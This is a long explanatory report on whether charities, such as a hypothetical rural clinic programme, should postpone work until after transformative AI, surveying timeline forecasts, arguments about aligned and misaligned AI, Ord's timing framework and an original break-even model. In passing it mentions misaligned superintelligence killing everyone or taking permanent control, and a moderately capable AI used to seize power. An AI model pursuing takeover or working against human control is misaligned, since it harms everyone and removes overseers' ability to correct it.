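# The Cost of Postponing Altruistic Work Until After Transformative AI

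## What does it mean to postpone altruistic work until after transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation as a whole, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Some people who run or fund charitable projects expect it within years and ask whether part of their work should wait for it. Postponing a project means stopping it now, or not starting it, while intending to do it or something equivalent once conditions have settled.

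The director of a health charity might have a five-year plan to build and staff rural clinics. Hiring, training and construction take the first two years, and the clinics treat patients for the other three. She thinks transformative AI may arrive in three years. If it does, the clinics will have treated patients for one year before the world around them starts to change, and she cannot tell whether they will then be more useful than she planned, redundant, or cut off from their donors. She could go ahead anyway, save the money and return to the project when the situation is clearer, or give the money to people working on AI safety.

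Most of the argument over choices like hers takes place within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and calculation, where a given amount of money or time does the most good. They sort the options into cause areas, broad fields of work such as global health, animal welfare or AI safety (keeping advanced AI from causing catastrophe). *Do Short AI Timelines Make Other Cause Areas Useless?* (2025), from Rethink Priorities, a think tank close to the movement, reports that people working outside AI often voiced doubts about the point of their own projects at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. It adds that some potential funders had the same doubts.

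One reason for the doubts is the hope that a superintelligent AI that shares human aims might wipe out malaria by itself. Another is that AI might disrupt a project's theory of change, the steps by which it should produce its benefit, making it wiser to build up resources and plan again later. Both are reasons to wait. The fear that a hostile AI will kill everyone is instead a reason to drop the clinics and work on preventing that.

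### Arrival and transition

In this debate, "timelines" are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares crossing this vague threshold to walking up a mountain into cloud, where hikers can't name the step at which they entered but at some point are plainly inside. His markers for having crossed it are that AI could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it will probably be seriously disrupted. Many forecasters instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually for a system that matches people across the range of mental work. They are mostly discussing the same turning point, but differences in their exact definitions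 can shift a forecast date by years.

Both the arrival date of advanced AI and the length of the transition that follows are unknown. The transition is the period from the first large effects of advanced AI until conditions are stable enough to plan in again. The phrase "after AGI" obscures this period by implying that the change would be immediate, but someone who waits for stability has to wait for both the arrival and the end of the transition. If AI arrives in three years and the transition lasts two, the clinic director returns to work after five years. If the transition lasts fifteen, she is away for eighteen, even though she predicted the arrival date correctly. Whether her programme can finish undisturbed depends only on the arrival date, but how long her patients go without a clinic also depends on the length of the transition.

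The length of the transition depends partly on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, separately predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when superintelligence will follow. In the group's best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, both happen within a single year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the same period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects an even slower transition. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* (2025), he expects three to six years between "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks that most people typically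 perform, and "full AGI", which can also achieve exceptional feats such as new scientific theories.

Hospitals, farms and parliaments may change more slowly than AI capabilities do. Rethink Priorities suggests thinking of the AI revolution as many events spread over time and place, a "protracted and patchy" process. In its example, AI invents a very cheap way to grow meat from cells, but companies still need years to build the plants. A commenter on the article disagrees and guesses that this would take a couple of years, since AI could also speed up the building and investors could pay for many plants at once. Both views are speculative, and a charity that plans to return after the transition is relying, knowingly or not, on one of them.

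### What waits, and what happens to it meanwhile

A charity can postpone spending, labour or research, and delay affects each differently. Money largely keeps its value, since a donor can invest this year's grant and make it later. The hours that nurses do not work in a clinic this year are lost, and the nurses will find other jobs, so postponing their work means having to find them again or train replacements. With research, the question usually stays the same while the means of answering it improve. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a report on how often farmed chickens suffer from a skin disease of the feet. Today somebody has to pay people to collect the data, but in the longer term AI could probably do much of the job. The drawback of waiting is that farmers and regulators will make decisions in the meantime without the answer.

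The director might therefore postpone only part of her work, for example by keeping her trained staff and existing clinics while saving the money she would have spent on new clinics.

She must also decide what to do with the money she frees. If she saves it, she is betting that it will do more good later and that she or her successors will still be able to direct it. Moving it to AI work is a different bet, although people often describe the two together. The Rethink Priorities researchers separate the claim that AI *undercuts* other projects, by making them nearly useless, from the claim that AI work *outweighs* them, by being more important. They address only the first, and a reader complained that the second was the main argument all along. The complaint is fair for career and funding choices, but the distinction matters for the question of waiting. A director who gives her clinic budget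 to AI safety need not believe that clinics can wait. She has given them up for something she ranks higher, and the money will not be there when the transition ends.

The freed resources can also sit idle. Hardly anyone would choose this, but a team that plans to wait can stop its old work and find nothing useful to do instead.

### Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. His 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 3 to 100 years. He compares this with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027* and a prominent forecaster of early dates. Kokotajlo was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, his median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. For the late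 end of the range, Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research company Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045.

Kokotajlo's figures are already out of date. On 5 November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of 11 weeks spent inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The worry is a feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next one sooner.

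Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that all of its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put his median forecast at the end of 2028. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August, the same group had reported that its timelines had barely changed.

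METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders who accept its finding are relying on METR's judgement. Ord objects that part of the jump in test scores came from one unusually large training run, and that without it progress looks about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were only the part METR could publish. Shlegeris now puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has passed its own threshold of two years' progress in one year.

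Another METR publication, dated 20 November, measures "time horizons". An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that AI is improving fast and that the improvement is getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task doubled every four months in METR's original plot. The updated plot, which adds much longer tasks, shows some abilities still growing exponentially. AI did less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff, for instance, found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

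Forecasters now disagree most about whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and that people remain central to the work. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), uses such records from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that performance on real tasks lags far behind the extrapolated curves and falls further behind each month. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), accepts most of the case for early dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear AI takeover usually think the extreme risks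 are a few years off.

Not all forecasts from inside the companies have changed. In September, Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026). He also called it premature to declare that AGI had been achieved. His colleague Demis Hassabis shortened his forecast from "five to 10 years" in December 2025 to two or three years in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (June 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected no AGI this decade.

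The date also depends on what companies and governments decide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. If countries agreed to slow down, that could add years.

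### Why a single year is a poor summary

Suppose the clinic director had started her five-year programme in early 2026, having heard only that Kokotajlo's forecast was "2030". She would have concluded that AI would arrive before the programme finished. His full distribution, as Ord breaks it down by American presidential terms, gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. On those numbers, her programme had a 37% to 50% chance of finishing first. On Ord's own distribution, with about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, it had about an 80% chance.

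The most likely year of arrival is no better a guide than the median. Kokotajlo's was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, because so much of the probability lay in a long tail of later years. A director who shuts her programme because AI is "three years away" may therefore wait much longer than three years. If Ord is right, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the wait for the transition to begin will outlast everyone now working for her.

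The November forecasts strongly suggest the opposite. If she starts in January 2027 instead, the AI Futures Project's numbers imply at least a 35% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work exists before her first clinic opens. Still, it would be a mistake to plan on 2027 instead of 2030. Mowshowitz, who thinks 2027 is a realistic possibility, says a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it has no fallback in case AI takes longer. Ord draws a similar lesson and thinks some slow projects are still worth starting.

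Waiting does little harm if transformative AI arrives soon and the transition is short, the money saved for the work holds its value and its owners can still spend it as they wish, and the work will be much easier or unnecessary afterwards. It does much more harm if the wait lasts for decades, if people or animals suffer in the meantime in ways that later work can't repair, if trained staff leave, or if the transition locks in laws and values that the work was meant to change.

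## Why might waiting do more good than acting now?

The clinic director might stop building out of hope that AI will cure malaria, fear that it will kill everyone, or an expectation that it will upset existing plans. In their 2025 article, the Rethink Priorities researchers examined all three arguments and found them weaker than many effective altruists assume.

### Leaving the problem to aligned AI

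An AI is aligned if it pursues the aims that people want it to pursue. The hopeful case for waiting has four premises:

1. Superintelligent AI will arrive soon and will be aligned.
2. It will find far better solutions than people can find now.
3. Those solutions will quickly reach whoever needs them.
4. Work done before then achieves little by comparison.

Albert (2025), in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, challenged people who expect aligned superintelligence to explain why they still spend time and money on problems that it will probably solve.

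Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) supports the second premise in detail. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and designs and directs experiments as well as analysing the data. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that a tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often years after they became possible. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR gene editing since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it. Amodei infers that progress is limited by a shortage of insight, which AI could supply, and guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts it could take only one year, because cells need time to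 grow and some experiments must be done in sequence. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he admits that his predictions could easily be wrong.

If he is roughly right, some work should wait. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, a chemist who does this today will make a difference only until the AI arrives, because its results will then far exceed hers.

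The years before AI arrives matter a great deal to a clinic but little to the chemist, whose compounds would need years of trials before they helped anyone. Someone replied to Albert that even if AI is certain to eradicate all disease in five years, many children will die of malaria before then, and donations could save some of them. The Rethink Priorities researchers make the same point. The fourth premise is therefore false for most projects that help people directly and soon.

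The third premise is doubtful even on Amodei's account. He thinks perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reasonably reach the poorest countries in 5 to 10 years, and that this will take a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy. If powerful AI arrives in three years, the director's patients would wait 8 to 13 years for perhaps half of the benefits. That effort would also need people who know how to run clinics.

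Alignment also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the AI to fight malaria. An aligned AI might reflect what most people want today, as shown by how they spend and vote, and most people spend little on strangers' health. It would presumably obey the law too, so someone would still have to campaign to change any law that blocks a good solution.

The researchers add that the argument would also justify postponing AI safety work, because an AI that solves everything would solve that too. This is only partly right. An aligned AI could cure malaria whenever it arrived, but somebody has to make AI safe before it becomes too powerful to correct. The objection does apply to safety research that later AI systems could do in time. Albert, for example, wants automated AI researchers to solve alignment because people are unlikely to manage it soon.

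Problems other than AI safety also have deadlines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several conditions under which leaving a problem to superintelligence fails. The problem may come too early, for example if a political leader uses a moderately capable AI to seize power and then controls the more capable ones. The opportunity to act may close. For example, governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and the last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. The solution may take years however clever its designers are, as when countries negotiate a new institution. One kind of bargain is possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of it, but once either country has superintelligence, it has no reason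 to share.

Eradicating malaria has no such deadline, since AI could do it just as well in 2040 as in 2030. But people who catch malaria before it is eradicated need help sooner.

### Obstacles that intelligence may not remove

The Rethink Priorities researchers propose judging whether AI would solve a particular problem by sorting the obstacles into four kinds: innovation (finding something that works), economic (making it affordable), political and legal (getting permission and public money), and cultural (getting people to accept it). They are most confident that AI can overcome obstacles to innovation, expect it to help with costs, and are much less sure that it will move politics or culture in a good direction.

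The more obstacles a project faces, and the more independent they are, the less likely AI is to solve the problem alone. For example, if AI has an 80% chance of overcoming each obstacle, a project that faces four independent obstacles has only a 41% chance of success.

The researchers also ask whether anyone would use AI to work against an altruistic cause. Their main example is factory farming, where AI could strengthen both sides.

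A new malaria drug comes out well on most of these tests. Finding one is mainly a problem of innovation. No industry profits from malaria, so no company will use AI to make the parasite more resistant to drugs, although the researchers concede that a terrorist might. Somebody still has to pay for the drug, approve it and get it to remote villages, and patients have to trust it. But the right invention can reduce those obstacles too. Amodei points out that malaria is hard to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it, so a vaccine that worked after one dose would make distribution much simpler. Scientists might also wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the disease by releasing some with an engineered gene that spreads through the population. That would take only a few centralized actions, though governments would have to permit them.

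HIV shows what can happen once the innovation exists. Drugs have turned the infection into a manageable condition, and a newer one, lenacapavir, prevents infection with two injections a year. Yet UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), the annual update from the United Nations AIDS agency, describes treatment as expanding slowly and unevenly. According to IBTimes UK's *The Science Has Done Its Part* (2026), 8.9 million of the 41 million people with HIV were not receiving treatment at the end of 2025. Each of the other obstacles plays a part:

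- **Economic:** Poor and middle-income countries had $17.6 billion for HIV programmes in 2025, and will need $21.9 billion a year by 2030.
- **Political and legal:** The Straits Times' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress* reports that American funding fell by 26% between 2024 and 2025, and international funding as a whole by 18%. Restrictive laws keep some patients away from care.
- **Cultural:** Stigma and discrimination discourage people from seeking tests and treatment.

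Campaigns against human rights and gender equality are gaining ground, according to allAfrica's *Decades of Gains Against Aids Could Unravel As HIV Funding Dries Up*. Their organisers could use AI to spread their message, and health workers could use it to counter them.

The Rethink Priorities researchers used HIV as their example of political failure and gave an estimate of 14 million lives lost between 2025 and 2030. The figure appears to come from a forecast by Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*. *USA's exit from the WHO and freeze on USAID funds globally* explains that the forecast covers extra deaths from all causes after cuts to the whole budget of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. AIDS deaths have so far kept falling, from 600,000 in 2024 to 570,000 in 2025, partly because governments moved quickly to protect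 treatment. Prevention suffered more, with about 446,000 fewer people receiving preventive drugs than the year before. UNAIDS warns that its estimates do not yet capture the full effect of the cuts.

The example still supports the researchers' main claim, since millions of people lack a treatment that already works. But the obstacles are less independent than the 41% calculation assumes. HIV programmes are vulnerable to budget cuts because patients need drugs for life. If AI found a cure that worked after one dose, a country would pay for each patient only once. Waiting for AI makes more sense where the missing invention would also remove the other obstacles.

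### The fear that AI will kill everyone

The pessimistic argument starts from the belief that superintelligent AI will probably be misaligned and will kill everyone or take control permanently. Nothing a health charity built would then last, so the best way to help patients is to prevent the disaster. People can accept this reasoning even if they disagree about whether animals count or how much the distant future matters.

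The Rethink Priorities researchers compare the threat from AI with the threat of nuclear war, which would also destroy most of what charities achieve, yet few people conclude from the nuclear threat that all other charitable work should stop. In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its long-term potential, at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons over the next century and 1 in 10 from AI. He has since revised the figures slightly. A hundredfold difference is a good reason to spend more on AI safety than on preventing nuclear war. But if the risk from AI is 1 in 10, the clinics keep at least nine-tenths of their expected value. This argument is much weaker for someone who puts the risk at 90%.

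The risk of human extinction counts against saving money for clinics until after the transition to transformative AI. Suppose a grant would do *k* times as much good after the transition as it would today if humanity survives, and let *p* be the chance that humanity does not survive. Waiting is better only if *k*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. With a 10% risk of extinction, the later grant has to do at least 11% more good than today's. With a 50% risk it has to do twice as much good, and with a 90% risk ten times as much. A director who fears extinction should either treat patients sooner or give the money to AI safety.

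Which of those is better depends on how much an extra dollar reduces the risk. Another person who replied to Albert doubted that their own money or time would affect AI at all. The Rethink Priorities researchers also worry that people afraid of AI helped found and fund some of the companies that sped it up. They point out that many bad outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship, would leave people and animals alive. Earlier work on rights, institutions and welfare might help prevent such outcomes.

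### Waiting for the dust to settle

The argument from upheaval applies whether AI turns out to be good or bad. AI will change what projects cost, what is possible and which problems are most urgent. It may also change what politicians will support and what people value. A five-year plan made today relies on conditions that may not last five years, whereas money can be spent on almost anything. The director should therefore build up resources and choose again once her options are clear.

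The researchers reply that people could almost always decide better if they waited to learn more, and that AI only makes this familiar problem larger. They also expect some knowledge to remain useful, such as how human psychology works or whether chickens can suffer. They warn against overconfidence by citing the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1951 that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of the three happened, and conventional weapons and ordinary diplomacy remained important. One failed prediction is weak evidence about AI, but Russell was also reasoning from a technology that did change the world.

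They also reply that if the director has no idea whether AI will help or hinder her clinics, the possibilities cancel out and her current plan is still her best option. This overlooks what she could learn by waiting. Suppose that $1 million spent on clinics will save either 200 lives or none, with equal chances, depending on how AI changes the country. The same money spent on another project would save 80 lives for certain. If she has to choose now, the clinics are better, because they save 100 lives on average. If she waits until she knows how AI has changed the country, she can fund the clinics if they will save 200 lives and the other project if they will save none, which saves 140 lives on average.

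Waiting is therefore worth 40 lives in this example, even though the good and bad possibilities cancel out. She loses that gain if the delay itself reduces the number of lives she can save by more than 40, whether because patients die in the meantime, the money loses value or her trained staff leave. She also gains little by waiting if the clinics would do most of their good before AI arrives, or if the future is just as unclear after the wait.

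The same uncertainty affects work on AI. A safety project designed for today's systems and laws could be obsolete in a few years, so the researchers favour AI projects that look useful across many possible futures. A donor who moves money from clinics to AI safety because the future is unpredictable needs some reason to think the safety project is more robust than the clinics.

### Partial losses and better uses

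Some readers thought the researchers had chosen a claim that was too easy to refute, that AI makes other work useless or nearly so. One proposed a more moderate version, in which AI reduces a project's expected value by 50% to 90%. Work that kept 30% of its value would still have some value, but donors might have good reason to move much of their money elsewhere.

Hayley Clatterbuck, who answered for Rethink Priorities, agreed that AI could greatly reduce the expected value of many projects but objected to applying a standard discount, because AI can also make present work more valuable. For example, she argued that restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does only moderate good while few people know how to make such weapons, but would do far more if people could learn how from AI. One critic doubted that AI raises the value of many projects.

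A flat discount is also misleading because AI can reduce only the benefits that come after it arrives. If it arrives three years into the director's plan, her clinics will already have delivered one of their three years of treatment. Losing 50% to 90% of the benefits from the other two years would reduce the programme's total value by 33% to 60%. Another commenter pointed out that insecticide-treated bed nets last only about three years, so a donor who buys them now has little reason to worry about AI unless it arrives within that time.

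Other critics cared less about whether AI reduces the good the clinics do than about whether AI safety does more good, which it can even if the clinics remain as useful as ever. Suppose the clinics save 100 lives per $1 million. If a donor thinks the same amount spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 500 lives, AI safety is the better choice even if AI has no effect on the clinics. If the donor values it at 60 lives, the clinics are the better choice unless AI reduces the good they do by more than 40%.

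One critic found it very plausible that AI safety outweighs nearly everything else, in which case the argument about undercutting hardly matters. Clatterbuck agreed that this would follow if AI safety did outweigh other causes in general, but doubted that it did. She added that donors and workers also have to consider what others already fund and what they themselves are good at. The researchers did not estimate how much good AI safety work does, so their article cannot settle this dispute. It does show that a donor who favours AI safety needs such an estimate, and cannot justify that choice just by pointing out that AI is coming.

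Another reader worried that people would use the article to justify small changes to their current work instead of asking whether they could do much more good elsewhere. Clatterbuck acknowledged the danger and said that no one had yet done a full study of which causes remain important if AI comes soon. Conrad (2026), a grantmaker for alternatives to meat, shares the worry. In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Conrad is about 70% confident that similar funders should prepare for AGI more than they do.

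### Ord's account of when work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how people should spread their work on existential risk over several decades. He identified one effect that makes later work more valuable and four that make earlier work more valuable.

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may discover that AI was not the greatest danger, that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. In any of these cases, she could have achieved more by starting later, when she knew what mattered.

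Course setting means working out which direction to take and changing to it. Ord's example is a movement that trains many specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. The sooner somebody notices the mistake, the fewer years of training are wasted.

Self-improvement covers any lasting gain in ability that takes little effort to maintain. A student who gets a degree at 22 can use it for longer than one who gets it at 50. Similarly, the earlier an organisation becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse, the longer it benefits.

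Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money invested at a few percent a year above inflation can buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can do better, because new members may recruit others. Ord thinks an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He warns that growth slows once the most interested people have joined, and that a movement that expands too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

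The last effect is serial depth, which matters when one stage of a job must finish before the next can begin. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many builders there are. A long chain of research may likewise need an early start. Ord is least certain about this effect because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

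His advice was to begin with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave most research on specific risks until later. His rough judgement was that doing such research too early would quite plausibly make it less than a tenth as valuable, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much. He also allowed for some early research, for example to find out whether a risk is real or to make the subject respectable among academics.

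The advice depended on having plenty of time. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave the same chance by 2050. He therefore expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. If recruiting makes a movement grow by 20% a year, one person's labour becomes that of about 95 people over 25 years, about 9 over the 12 years until 2038 (Ord's current median date for transformative AI), and fewer than 2 over three years. For somebody who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the same reasoning that favoured recruiting in 2014 now favours direct work on AI safety, because there is little time left for growth and the problem is near enough for people to see what it involves.

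Ord's account doesn't fully apply to the director's clinics, because her patients suffer if she treats them later. Work to prevent a catastrophe only has to be finished before the catastrophe, so nobody suffers because a researcher did it in 2030 instead of 2020. Nearsightedness is a good reason for the director not to commit to buildings that will open in the middle of the transition, but the patients she could treat next year are a reason to act that Ord didn't need to consider.

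### Which premises depend on a fast transition

Some of the premises do not depend on how long the transition lasts. AI could transform drug discovery in the first few years even if the rest of society took decades to adapt, so a chemist might be right to stop searching for drugs by hand. Extinction would also end the clinics' work whether it came early or late.

The hope of leaving malaria to AI depends on speed. If new treatments reached poor countries within a year or two of their invention, the director's pause would leave her patients without treatment for much less than the 8 to 13 years implied by Amodei's estimate. The argument from upheaval depends on speed even more, because waiting does no good until the upheaval ends. If the transition lasts 15 years, the 40 lives she gained by choosing better have to make up for 15 years of lost treatment, plus the treatment lost while waiting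 for AI to arrive. She might be able to resume sooner if health care settles down before politics does.

The pessimistic argument depends on a single decisive event after which nothing else matters. If AI instead changes the world in many stages, the clinics can do good during most of them, and people have more chances to notice and correct a dangerous system.

A fast transition is also a reason to start some work sooner. Treaties, new institutions and changes of leadership take years, so the faster AI develops, the less of that work people can finish before somebody controls a superintelligence. A donor who expects AI to take over the clinics' work within a few years should also expect very little time to influence who controls that AI.

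## How does the length of the transition change the cost of waiting?

The clinic director loses something each year she waits, while most of what she hopes to gain comes at the end. The model below, which is original to this report, puts the loss and the gain on one scale. It is an illustration, and its inputs are guesses.

### A break-even model

Suppose the director holds her resources for *L* years, counted from today until conditions are stable enough for her to resume. Compared with using them now, they will be worth

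V = k × p × ((1 + r)(1 − d))^L

- *k* is how many times as much good a unit of work does after the transition as it does today.
- *p* is the chance that patients will still need the work and that she will still have the means to do it. (In the test for extinction risk above, *p* was the chance that humanity does not survive.)
- *r* is the yearly return on her savings after inflation.
- *d* is the share of her capacity that she loses each year. Capacity means the staff, skills, relationships and organisations that turn money into results.

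Waiting does more good if *V* is greater than 1. With *k* = 2, *p* = 0.6, *r* = 5% and *d* = 10%, waiting doubles the effect of the work but leaves a 60% chance of being able to do it, so *V* starts at 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Each year of waiting then multiplies *V* by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945, a loss of 5.5%. *V* is about 1.07 after two years, falls to 1 after roughly 3.2 years, and is about 0.68 after ten.

Those 3.2 years have to cover both the time until AI arrives and the transition. If AI arrives in three years, the director will have used nearly all of them before the transition begins. A two-year transition would then reduce *V* to 0.90, and a fifteen-year transition would reduce it to 0.43.

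She doesn't know *L*. She gains 7% if the wait is two years and loses 32% if it is ten, so if the two are equally likely, *V* averages about 0.88 and waiting is the worse choice. She would have to be more than about 82% sure of the two-year wait for waiting to be better on average.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Inputs | V after 2 years | V after 10 years | Break-even wait |
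|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.07 | 0.68 | 3.2 years |
| k = 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.44 | none |
| k = 4 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 15.5 years |
| p = 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.45 | none |
| p = 0.9 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 10.4 years |
| d = 5% | 1.19 | 1.17 | 73 years |
| d = 20% | 0.85 | 0.21 | 1 year |

Which input matters most depends on the length of the wait. Halving *k* or *p* halves *V* however long she waits, but the effect of *d* compounds. Doubling *d* from 10% to 20% reduces *V* by 21% over two years and by 69% over ten. After about six years, it reduces *V* more than halving *k* or *p* does. Someone who expects a short wait should therefore worry mostly about whether later work will be better and still possible, but what happens to the staff matters more if the wait is long.

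If *d* is below about 4.8%, her savings grow faster than her capacity shrinks, so a longer wait is better. A donor who holds only cash may be in this position, because he can pay somebody else to run clinics later, as long as somebody else keeps clinics running until then. The 10% used here is a placeholder, and how fast idle organisations decay is an empirical question.

The effect of *p* is less obvious. If AI might eradicate malaria, the chance that anyone will need a malaria clinic afterwards goes down, and so does *V*. The hope that AI will solve a problem is a reason against saving money *for that problem*, so a donor who has this hope should help today's patients or give the money to something else. The means to do the work can also disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. Conrad argues that in 2023 and 2024 global health and climate funders gave too little weight to a roughly even chance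 of a second Trump presidency, and that most were unprepared when his administration dismantled USAID.

The formula treats *k* and *p* as fixed, though both probably change with time. If there is an extra 3% chance each year that the need or the means will disappear, the break-even wait falls from 3.2 years to 2.1. If a clinic's tools keep improving during the transition, a longer wait also raises *k*, but *k* would have to rise by about 5.8% a year to offset the yearly loss.

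The model accounts for deaths during the wait only by requiring *V* to exceed 1. If $1 million would save 100 lives now, waiting because *V* is 1.07 means letting those 100 people die to save 107 others later. A director may refuse that trade even though it would save more lives. The model also leaves out harm that compounds, as when an untreated infection spreads.

The model fails when work has a deadline. A campaign to amend a bill is worth nothing once parliament has passed it, but the formula would reduce its value by only a few percent a year. Work to change laws or values also loses its value if they become locked in, meaning very hard to change, and that loss is permanent.

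Two other omissions make waiting look worse than it is. If the clinics turn out to be unnecessary, the money saved for them can be used for something else, which is why the director in the earlier example could gain 40 lives by choosing after the uncertainty had cleared. She can also change her mind and resume early. She could spend some of the money and save the rest, although working out how much to spend each year needs a fuller model than this one.

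### How long might the wait be?

People who expect very rapid change do not necessarily expect a short transition. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in ten years or less. The human research workforce grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. This difference matters little while people do nearly all research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, its growth rate determines how fast total research effort grows.

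Research has diminishing returns, since people make the easy discoveries first and extra researchers often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in total research effort, or roughly a doubling every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, yet research effort still grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. With such a wide margin, their estimates could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. A larger doubt is whether thinking can substitute for experiments as much as they assume.

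For the director, a century of progress in a decade means about ten years of upheaval. If the upheaval begins in three years, *L* is 13, and later work has to do about 3.5 times as much good as present work for waiting to be worthwhile. After a century of medical progress, a gain that large seems quite possible for work on a drug, but less likely for a negotiation with a health ministry. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that people and institutions will not speed up along with the technology. They compare the result to living through the last hundred years of invention while awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

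A century of progress is also an average across fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the world could reach it with no advance in medicine if mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely little on experiments moved fast enough. They expect physical production to speed up later than research, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. After that, output might double every few years or even every few months. Clinics depend on drug trials, buildings and trained nurses, so they could be among the last places to improve.

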